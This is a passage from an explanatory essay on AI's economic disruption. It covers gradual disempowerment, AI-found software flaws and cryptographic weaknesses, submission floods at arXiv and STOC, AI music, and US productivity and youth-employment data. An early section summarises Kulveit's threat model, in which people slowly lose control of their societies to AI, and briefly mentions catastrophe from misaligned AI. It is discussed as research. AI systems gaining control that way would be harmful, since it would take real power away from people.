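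Exposure to AI is probably less concentrated in particular towns, since office jobs are spread widely. That would spare many places the collapse of a whole local economy. But a displaced office worker might then find the same shortage of jobs wherever she moved.

### Slow change that nobody stops

The weavers and the factory workers knew that something had gone wrong. Jan Kulveit and his colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies without noticing that anything had gone wrong. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Personal income and payroll taxes, for example, bring in more than four fifths of US federal revenue. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI and would have less need for healthy, educated or contented citizens.

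A gradual change can be disruptive even if no single step looks dangerous. A ministry might let AI draft its rules because the drafts are better, a company might let AI choose its suppliers because its rivals already do, and people might spend more time with AI-made films and AI companions. Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another, since people with less economic power would have less political influence to protect what they had left. They fear a permanent loss of human control, which would be a catastrophe, but the earlier stages, in which ordinary people's work and votes count for less each year, would be disruption.

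*Position* (2026), which favours taxing AI according to how much text it processes, argues that the law may fail to keep up with even slow change, because lawmakers may lose the motive to act. It therefore proposes that governments pass the tax while they still depend on their citizens' work. It compares the danger to that in countries that depend on oil revenue, and claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That claim is wrong, but these citizens do have little say in how their countries are run. Norway had a well-established democracy before it found oil and has kept it, which is some support for building the institutions first.

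*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay of rough notes on Kulveit's paper, raises several objections to it. People who lose their wages can still own shares, and AI could invest the income for them. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it. The leaders of large states and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep their power, and honest AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose it. The essay's author finds the paper's argument convincing mainly if AI does not really do what people want, or if a few people come to control everyone else. He guesses that all humans losing power even though AI behaves well is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

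These are good objections to the most extreme outcome, but much of the disruption would remain even if they are right. Even on the essay's account, only a small fraction of people would own substantial capital. People whose work has no value would depend entirely on property rights and benefits that the state may change, and if they lost their savings, they couldn't go back to work as people usually can today. A society in which most people live that way has changed enormously, even if a few remain very powerful.

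The essay also points out that a slow problem leaves time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. But time helps only if people still have the means and the will to act. Climate change has been slow and thoroughly documented, yet governments have done less than their own scientific advisers recommend.

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as passive. Judging by history, groups that lose income and status organise to resist the loss, and many of the people AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be good at organising. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could help the police contain a revolt. The history of the British monarchy supports both sides. The Crown lost nearly all its power while officials went on collecting taxes in its name, so formal authority can survive long after real control has gone. But removing that power took a civil war, the execution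 of one king and the overthrow of another, all of which were obvious at the time.

### Rapid change with a way out

After the Second World War, the United States went through a much faster change than the China shock, and it is hard to find a larger movement of workers in so short a time. About 10 million people, equal to roughly a sixth of the labour force, left the armed forces between mid-1945 and mid-1947, while factories stopped making weapons. Unemployment averaged just under 4 percent in both 1946 and 1947, partly because many women who lost their wartime jobs stopped looking for work and so weren't counted as unemployed.

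The former soldiers had advantages that the furniture workers lacked. Most were young, and they came from all over the country. Households had wartime savings to spend on cars and homes. Many of the former soldiers had a legal right to their old jobs, and nearly 8 million eventually used government money for education or training.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares the arguments that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the investor Ray Dalio made in podcast interviews, and finds that they disagree about whether job losses from AI will correct themselves without government action. The United States did not rely on the job market to correct itself in 1945. In the towns that lost their factories to Chinese competition, the job market recovered too late to help most of the people who needed it.

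Speed is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for disruption. Changes in American farming took a century to transform how the whole country worked, and British workers waited two generations to share in the gains from a slow boom. Demobilisation was extremely fast, but most of the soldiers had somewhere to go. Speed does the most harm when jobs disappear faster than people can retire or move, and when many occupations shrink together. AI could meet both conditions. If AI took 30 years to halve the number of office jobs, few people would have to be dismissed, but income and political influence could still pass to whoever owned the systems.

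## Disruptions that need only a few users

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a slow transformation because thousands of firms have to change first, but they make an exception for attackers, who don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt AI. Several events of 2026 suggest that the exception covers more than deliberate attacks.

A few users can matter because one success sometimes creates work for many other people. Suppose someone uses AI to find a flaw in a program that 10,000 organisations use, and each organisation needs five hours to test and install the repair. The repair takes 50,000 hours in total, or about 25 years of one person's working time, and most of the organisations may never have used AI.

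A few users can also overload an institution that accepts work from anybody. For example, a journal might receive one paper a month from each of 1,000 authors. If ten of them started using AI to send 100 papers a month each, the journal would receive 1,990 papers a month, nearly double its previous workload, even though the other 99 percent of authors had changed nothing.

### Software flaws and Claude Mythos Preview

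On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for public release. It gave access to a few major technology companies and other selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, urged governments to treat the model as a national security risk. It added that AI models had already shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025.

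The size of Mythos Preview's leap depends on which skill is measured. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a software flaw from exploiting it, which means using the flaw to make the software do something it should not. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them about exploiting flaws, into a single score. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

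The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. According to Epoch AI, the number of serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 well-known organisations was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had offered the participants up to $100 million of free use, so they were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

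The people who run the software have to install the repair whether a better model or a bigger budget led to the flaw's discovery, and they had to start within weeks of the announcement.

There is much less evidence about attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The institute could not tell whether the model could seriously threaten well-defended systems, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. The rise in recorded flaws measures defenders' work and doesn't show that break-ins became more common.

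Restricting the model also delayed wider access to its abilities for only a limited time. If Epoch AI's trend held, other leading models would reach the same level by about November 2026. Anthropic itself released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI expects that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

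### Cryptography

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind most of today's systems, so governments are moving to *post-quantum* cryptography, which relies on different ones. Two of the new American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, hide secrets in lattices, which are grids of points in very many dimensions.

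On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum algorithm that attacks some of these lattice problems. Two weeks earlier, it had shown the work to several cryptographers from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026).

The panel published its judgement the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the advance concerns how fast the cost of an attack grows as the lattices get larger. If *n* is the size of each structured part of the lattice, the cost grows roughly like this:

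cost of the new attack ≈ n^(log n)

Cryptographers had expected growth much closer to exponential, such as 2^n. Doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies 2^n by a number with 78 digits, but multiplies n^(log n) by only about 131,000 (with logarithms to base 2). However, the formula leaves out large factors, and the two standards keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding more parts. The new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the weakest versions of the standards. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are already impractical.

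The panel therefore advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, since a quantum computer could break their current systems much more easily. It expected somebody to improve the attack soon and wanted standards bodies to approve alternatives based on other mathematics. On 3 December NIST (2026), the US agency responsible for the standards, said that it remained confident in them. The published results thus required very little action from anyone. Mallory Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, makes the general point that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break any system people use.

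In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for a future standard. HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack became public, according to the company newsletter qtonicquantum, though Anthropic had told them about it in June. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review, but no working system depended on it.

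Unpublished discoveries had a much larger effect. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies have not said which systems have them.

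US security agencies had announced the discoveries three days earlier. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects classified networks, urged the operators of those networks to speed up their move to new encryption. By 4 December, the browser makers Google and Mozilla had announced that they were dropping a widely used standard based on elliptic-curve mathematics, which is common in today's encryption (AsiaOne, *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*, 2026).

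The timetable for everyone else is getting shorter too. A presidential order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2030 to change how they exchange encryption keys on their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish the migration. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own in the first half of 2027. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that NIST will soon publish an earlier schedule for retiring the old standards. He worries that a rushed migration will cost far more than a planned one and could take important systems down.

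Investors reacted within a day. Bitcoin, whose owners use elliptic-curve signatures to spend their coins, was down almost 14 percent at its lowest point on 3 December, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). Two days later it was below $41,000, about half its level in early November (Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026)).

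The official warning probably did not cause the whole loss. Bitcoin had already fallen to about $59,000 before the slump on 3 December, more than a quarter below its early-November price, and investors were expecting higher interest rates. Rumours about broken encryption may have caused some of the earlier fall. Share prices hardly moved. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, opened 0.6 percent lower, and London's main index was near a record.

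The discoveries may also change who is allowed to do this kind of mathematics. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency is also considering security clearances for such work and a right to see important findings first (Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026)). It is not clear whether these rules would be binding. Soghoian expects them to fail because foreign companies could do the same research.

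### Research papers

arXiv is a website where scientists post papers before peer review. In September 2026 it received 40,363 submissions, about twice as many as two years earlier, according to its own *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI.

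Submissions to arXiv rose anyway, by 4 percent to 42,152 in October, a record at the time (Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). In the imaginary journal with ten very prolific authors, a limit of two papers each would have cut the total from 1,990 to 1,010. October is usually a busy month and co-authors can take turns submitting, so the limit may have prevented a bigger increase. Still, if a few people posting dozens of papers had caused most of the growth, the total should have fallen. It looks more likely that many scientists each began to write somewhat more.

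arXiv therefore shows how exposed an open institution is, though it is a poor example of disruption by a few users. Its workload doubled in two years without arXiv deciding to adopt AI, and without universities or journals having to reorganise.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had a similar problem. The 2027 organisers write in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. They limited authors to five submissions each and required a video of an author explaining the work. They also made submissions public under the authors' names, so a careless paper now does some harm to its author's reputation.

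The previous two conferences received about 800 submissions each. The public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November. If each paper gets three reviews, reviewers will have to write about 5,000 instead of 2,400. The organisers allow reviewers to use AI, which may help, but someone still has to decide whether a result matters.

AI has also produced important proofs, so a simple filter for AI-written papers would do harm. The effects are also spreading from publishing to careers. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a proposal by a group of theory professors that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. If departments adopt this, a long list of recent papers will no longer help much in getting a job.

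### Music

Deezer, a music streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days they make up more than half of uploads, but they account for only 1 to 3 percent of listening, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Deezer labels these tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations.

In 2025, up to 85 percent of the streams of AI tracks were fraudulent, typically generated by software that somebody had set up to collect royalties. If that share still held, genuine listening to AI music would be as low as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams. Deezer doesn't report how many people upload the tracks, but there could be few of them, since one person with a music generator can produce thousands of tracks.

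So far, AI-generated uploads have made work for Deezer but hardly changed what its customers hear. Their low share of listening is weaker evidence that musicians are safe, because it is partly due to Deezer's own filter, and newly uploaded songs by people also compete with decades of older music. These figures would not include a composer who lost an advertising commission because the client used AI.

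### How far the effects spread

Institutions responded quickly where somebody controlled access. Deezer could change its own recommendations, and Google and Mozilla can change the encryption in a very large number of browsers with an update. Nobody has that power over bitcoin. Standard Chartered halved its forecast for bitcoin's 2027 price to $100,000, warning that the network's decentralised governance could slow the upgrade, according to Inquisitr. A quick response may not succeed, as arXiv's October figures show.

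The effects in music and publishing have stayed mostly within those fields, though the hiring proposal could change how some academics earn a living. The search for software flaws has made extra work wherever people use the software, but there is no sign yet that it has changed how most people work. These cases are not evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow economic change.

Cryptography has had the widest effect. A few researchers with unreleased models have changed the plans of governments and technology companies, and many investors have lost money. But most of these organisations were already going to replace their encryption, and if the work goes well, the public will hardly notice. The replacement is large and urgent, but it is not yet a disruption because it has hardly changed how most people work, earn or are governed.

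That could change if the NSA's restrictions became permanent or if an attacker found the same weaknesses before the migration was complete. Some of the damage would then be impossible to repair, because new encryption cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied. Matishak and Martin report the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later.

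## What output and productivity figures show

A few prolific authors can double a journal's workload without affecting any national statistic, but if AI changed how most people work, output per hour should eventually rise. US output per hour has been growing faster than it did in the 2010s, and in the third quarter of 2026 it grew faster than in any quarter since 2020. Economists disagree about how much of the faster growth is due to AI.

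### Faster growth since 2022

In a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson reports that US labour productivity has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. Ten years at the faster rate would leave GDP per person 7 percent higher than ten years at the slower one. That would be a substantial gain, but productivity grew by nearly 3 percent a year during the computer boom of 1995 to 2004.

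The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson saw a stronger signal in the figures for 2025. In February 2026 the government cut its count of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000. The same output from fewer workers means higher productivity, and he estimated that productivity grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his conclusion that the country was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", though he said it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend.

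Part of his evidence soon weakened. When he wrote, estimates put GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 3.7 percent. The first official figure was 1.4 percent, partly because of a government shutdown, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Brown (2026) reports the latest figure, 0.2 percent, in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The Economist adds that output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950, so the gap in 2025 was not especially unusual.

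Productivity growth then slowed in early 2026 before rising sharply in the summer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, has the latest figures:

| Period | Labour productivity growth, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 and first quarter of 2026 | About 1.3 percent on average (implied by the other figures) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.1 percent |
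| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.9 percent |
| Four quarters to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 percent |

Single quarters are a poor guide because they vary so much and the Bureau revises them heavily. It first put third-quarter growth at 3.6 percent. Its first figure for the second quarter was 1.4 percent, according to Newsroom America, and it later raised that by half. GDP growth also varied, reaching an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter but averaging only about 2.2 percent over the four quarters, well below the sustained 4 to 5 percent that would be good evidence of disruption.

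The Bureau of Labor Statistics also reports that workers received 52.7 percent of business output in the third quarter, the lowest labour share since its records began in 1947. This is relevant if disruption includes changes in how people earn their living. But the share had been falling for years before ChatGPT, so the record low does not show that AI caused it.

### Whether AI is the cause

Productivity growth picked up in mid-2022, several months before ChatGPT's release, when spending on AI was still tiny relative to the economy. Syverson therefore doubts that AI alone started it. During the pandemic, Americans changed jobs and founded companies at unusually high rates, which fits the timing better. AI could still have added to the growth later, as adoption and investment rose.

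If AI were responsible, productivity should have sped up most in the industries that use it most. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Kansas City Fed bulletin, found that industries with higher AI adoption tended to have faster productivity growth, but adoption explained little of the national increase. A small set of industries accounted for most of the gains. Within professional services, for example, the gains came mainly from computer systems design and a miscellaneous category.

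Syverson ran a similar test and also found a positive relationship, but it was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail weakened it most, because shops became much more productive while using little AI. The relationship was more than twice as strong without retail, but he warns that leaving out an industry because it doesn't fit the pattern makes the result statistically unreliable.

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) compared industries by how exposed their work is to AI. The most exposed industries, such as information and finance, appeared to have faster productivity growth, but the trends in all the groups had been fairly consistent over time. The faster growth therefore seems to predate generative AI, which makes it weak evidence of AI's effect.

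Total factor productivity (TFP), which does not rise just because workers get more equipment, is the least encouraging measure. If capital receives 40 percent of income and firms give workers 5 percent more equipment per hour worked, labour productivity rises by 2 percent with no growth in TFP. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that TFP, adjusted for how intensively firms use their machines and staff, grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. So far, labour productivity gains seem to have come mostly from workers having more capital. TFP is hard to measure, though, because it includes the errors in all the other figures used to calculate it.

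### Growth from building data centres

A new data centre adds to GDP before anybody uses it, by an amount that depends on where the equipment comes from. If a company spends $10 billion on a US data centre, including $6 billion on imported servers, investment rises by $10 billion. Statisticians then subtract the $6 billion of imports because they were produced abroad, so US GDP rises by $4 billion. The company's spending adds to growth again the next year only if it is higher than in the first.

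This is why published estimates differ so much. Gizmodo reports that the Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in information-processing equipment and software, while Goldman Sachs put AI's contribution for all of 2025 at basically zero. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculated without subtracting imports that technology investment made up 50.2 percent of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

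The Federal Reserve economists' estimate for the first quarter of 2026 does allow for imports. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), they found that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to growth of 2.1 percent, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that imports of computers and chips roughly cancelled out investment in computers and software in the third quarter. That comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which relies much more on American workers.

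Even the net figures may overstate what AI added, because some of the money spent on AI would otherwise have gone into other investments. The Minneapolis Fed notes that total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of US GDP since 2018, despite the surge in AI spending.

Building AI infrastructure can also make workers look more productive. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a note from an Australian fund manager, argues that AI investment raises output but needs little labour, so output per hour rises even if no office worker saves time. This is probably only part of the explanation, because imported servers add nothing to US output and building sites need workers.

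The benefits of using AI appear elsewhere in the accounts. If the translation agency pays for an AI system and translates more contracts with the same staff, the gain counts as output of the translation industry. Growth of this kind could continue after companies stopped building data centres, although the fall in investment would itself reduce growth.

### What firms report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey of the subject, covering nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The researchers worked with three central banks and an Australian university, which already ran regular business surveys. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. Paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors, but the American and British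 executives in this survey were unpaid, and survey staff confirmed their identities.

About 69 percent of the firms used some form of AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In the first version of the paper, released in February, Yotzov and colleagues reported that over 80 percent of firms had seen no effect on employment or productivity in the past three years. In the March revision, the share was 89 percent for productivity and more than 90 percent for employment. Firms reported an average productivity gain of 0.29 percent over the three years.

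That average is rough because executives chose among five answers, from a large fall to a large rise, and Yotzov and colleagues assigned a number to each, such as 2.5 percent for a small rise. Executives could also easily miss a real gain. American employees in a companion survey used AI for about 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5 percent of a 40-hour week. If employees produced a quarter more in those hours, the whole firm's output would rise by about 1.1 percent, which few managers could distinguish from a good month of sales.

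The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, and by about 2.3 percent in the United States. Their earlier forecasts of their own sales and employment had been fairly accurate, but they had no comparable experience forecasting AI's effects.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found more benefit in another survey, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, which covered nearly 750 corporate executives. The executives generally reported gains, with the largest in fields such as finance and professional services, according to a summary by the bank BMO. But the perceived gains were bigger than those the researchers could find in measures such as revenue, according to Bove (2026) in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*. The researchers attributed the difference to delays before the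 extra output appears.

Profits show little change so far. In the consultancy McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent. This measure could miss real gains, because competition may force companies to pass savings on to customers.

Executives talk about AI with more enthusiasm when they address investors. Economists at the St. Louis Fed used an AI model to search about 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls by listed American companies. By the end of 2025, about 15 percent of what executives said about productivity concerned AI, but around 95 percent of those remarks were about future gains, according to Lichtenberg. The share about future gains had held steady since 2023. If AI had already been producing large benefits, more executives should have started to report them. The firms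 that spoke positively about AI had also raised their investment, so they were acting on their optimism.

### Why savings on single tasks do not add up

Controlled studies have found much larger gains than these surveys. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for a writing task by 40 percent and improved the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-service agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve about 15 percent more problems per hour, with larger gains for beginners.

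These results are compatible with a small effect on a whole firm. Imagine an employee who writes for four hours of a 40-hour week.

1. AI could save her 40 percent of that time, or 96 minutes.
2. She uses it for only half of her writing, which leaves a saving of 48 minutes.
3. Checking the drafts takes back 12 minutes, which leaves 36.

Thirty-six minutes is 1.5 percent of her working week. Whether her employer gains anything depends on how she uses the time. She may answer more email, or finish a report sooner that waits just as long for her manager's approval. Bove describes a study of 200 employees at an American technology company who saved time with AI but often filled it with other work, took fewer breaks and ended up working longer. The firm has to reorganise to turn the saved time into output, as factories had to when they adopted electric motors.

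Soto and colleagues also point to bottlenecks elsewhere in the firm, and note that many experiments involve information work and provide little evidence about other industries.

People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the mistaken belief is still a reason to prefer measured output to reports of time saved. An earlier St. Louis Fed estimate that generative AI had raised US productivity by 1.1 percent by late 2024 was based on such reports.

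Some real gains may be missing from the statistics. Serdar Ozkan, one of the economists who studied the earnings calls, told Lichtenberg that AI makes some products so abundant that they lose value, and the gain disappears from the figures. But statisticians try to remove price changes from output, so the gain disappears only if the price index fails to record the fall in price. If an agency translates twice as many pages at half the price, its revenue is unchanged, but its measured output doubles as long as the index records the lower price. Soto and colleagues consider unrecorded price falls a real problem in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue.

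### The Solow paradox and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, after decades of spending on computers. People who expect a similar delay with AI call the present situation a new Solow paradox.

Solow's remark describes a delay but doesn't explain it. It suggests that productivity growth will speed up some years after the investment, both in industries that use the technology and in those that make it. That won't happen if AI has no effect on productivity. Electricity and computers are famous examples because they eventually raised productivity, so they can't show how often slow early growth is followed by faster growth. Smartphones and cloud computing spread widely in the 2010s, but productivity still grew by only 1.5 percent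 a year.

The *productivity J-curve*, developed by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson, is one explanation for the delay. Retraining staff and reorganising work are investments because they help a firm produce more later, but accountants usually record them as ordinary costs.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of output a year, or $10 million in total. It assigns five of them to reorganise the business around AI for a year. The other 95 produce $9.5 million, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent, even though the five have produced something valuable. The next year all 100 return to normal work, and the new organisation lets them produce $10.8 million. Measured productivity rises by nearly 14 percent, which is too high because some of the output comes from an asset that nobody counted. Measured productivity therefore traces a J-shaped curve, dipping before it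 climbs.

If the J-curve explains the weak figures, firms should now be spending heavily on reorganisation, and counting that spending as investment should raise measured productivity today. The firms that spend the most should at first appear less productive than their competitors, then more productive later. If AI has no effect, none of this should happen.

The J-curve theory is hard to disprove in the short run. In earlier research, Syverson and his co-authors found that productivity could be understated for well over a decade, so even years of poor growth would be compatible with the theory. It also fits the present evidence imperfectly. Statisticians already count data centres, and executives who use AI for 1.5 hours a week have probably not reorganised much yet, so the hidden investment may still be small. Labour productivity growth has also sped up, whereas the theory predicts an initial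 dip. This could mean that earlier hidden investment is now raising output, as Brynjolfsson believes, or that something other than AI is raising productivity.

### Telling a small effect from the start of a large one

A small effect and a large one look alike at first, as slow and fast adoption do. Suppose AI added 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025, slightly more than Acemoglu's estimate implies for an average year. Its contribution could then stay the same every year or double every year. These two paths differ by only 0.1 points in 2026, far less than the Bureau's usual revisions, but by 0.7 points in 2028 and 3.1 points in 2030.

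Weak figures today are therefore only slight evidence that the effect will stay small. Suppose someone considers a small and a large effect equally likely. She thinks there is a 90 percent chance of seeing figures like today's if the effect stays small, and a 75 percent chance if a large one is starting. After seeing them, she should raise her probability of a small effect only from 50 to about 55 percent.

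Productivity figures were just as unclear during the 1990s boom. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy had entered a long period of fast growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the estimate was 57 percent based on labour productivity and 21 percent based on TFP. With data ending in 1997, when the computer boom was already under way, the results were also uncertain, and labour productivity again looked more promising than TFP. The 1990s show that a boom can begin with figures like these, but not that such figures usually lead to one.

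Four measures together could separate the two possibilities:

| Measure | Latest figure | If the effect stays small | If a large effect is starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth | 2.4 percent in the past year | No lasting rise | 3 percent or more on average in 2027 and 2028 |
| Adjusted TFP growth | 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026 | No lasting rise due to AI | A clear rise that lasts for several years |
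| Industries that use AI most, compared with the rest | Trends much as before | No new gap | A gap that widens in many industries |
| Productivity gain that firms attribute to AI | 0.29 percent over three years | Below the 1.4 percent they forecast | Above that forecast and still rising |

Labour productivity is the least reliable of these indicators, since other causes, such as a construction boom, could raise it. A widening gap between industries would be better evidence, particularly if total factor productivity also rose.

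The end of 2028 is a reasonable date for a first judgement. The executives' three-year forecast ends around then, and Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year. Economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum expect most industries to see notable gains only from about mid-2028, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). At the start of 2026, they expected these gains sooner. If the expected date keeps moving back, that will be evidence against a large effect. The Bureau's next productivity figures are due on 4 February 2027, but they will add only one quarter of data, which is too little to settle much.

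A well-known bet on US productivity growth will be weaker evidence of AI's effect than it seems. Brynjolfsson bet the economist Robert Gordon that growth would average more than 1.8 percent a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a blog post by one of Brynjolfsson's co-authors. Growth has averaged 2.3 percent since late 2019, so Gordon would win only if it averaged less than about 0.8 percent a year from now on. Brynjolfsson could win even if AI added nothing, because much of his lead comes from growth that AI probably did not cause.

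## What employment and hiring figures show

A productivity gain must be large to show up in national statistics, but payroll records let researchers look at one age group in one kind of job. In the United States, employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in the occupations where AI can do the most work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations has held up. Total employment shows no comparable effect. Economists disagree about whether AI caused the weak hiring of young people, and studies from other countries have conflicting results.

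### How researchers measure exposure

Nobody counts the jobs lost to AI, so most studies sort occupations by *exposure*, meaning how much of the work AI could do or help with, and compare employment in each group since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

One widely used score of exposure to AI comes from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. It starts from O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time the task takes without loss of quality. It counts half if that would need extra software built on the model, and otherwise it counts zero. Suppose a bookkeeper has 20 tasks, of which 8 count fully, 6 count half and 6 count zero. Her exposure is (8 + 3) ÷ 20, or 55 percent.

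The score doesn't distinguish a tool that replaces a bookkeeper from one that helps her, and it measures what AI could do rather than what people use it for. The Anthropic Economic Index avoids both problems by matching real conversations with Claude to the same list of tasks and recording whether people handed the task over or asked for help with it. But it covers only one company's customers.

### Young Americans in exposed jobs

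The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed a fixed set of its client firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three:

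shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025 and is still growing. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The 19 percent is a relative shortfall between two groups of jobs, not the share of young people who have lost work to AI. Suppose 100 young people work in offices and 100 in care homes. Offices then hire ten fewer, and those ten take care jobs instead. Offices now employ 90 and care homes 110, a shortfall of 18 percent, although all 200 have jobs and only ten work in a different field than they otherwise would have. The 19 percent seems to partly reflect a shift like this. Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 2 percent, but it grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 percent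 among people aged 35 to 40.

The pattern of job losses is more consistent with AI as a cause than the total is. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to Claude. In occupations where people mainly ask it for help, young people's employment did not fall similarly, and employment of workers over 40 tended to grow. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19 percent in the states where Claude use is highest, and the fall was smallest in the states where use is lowest.

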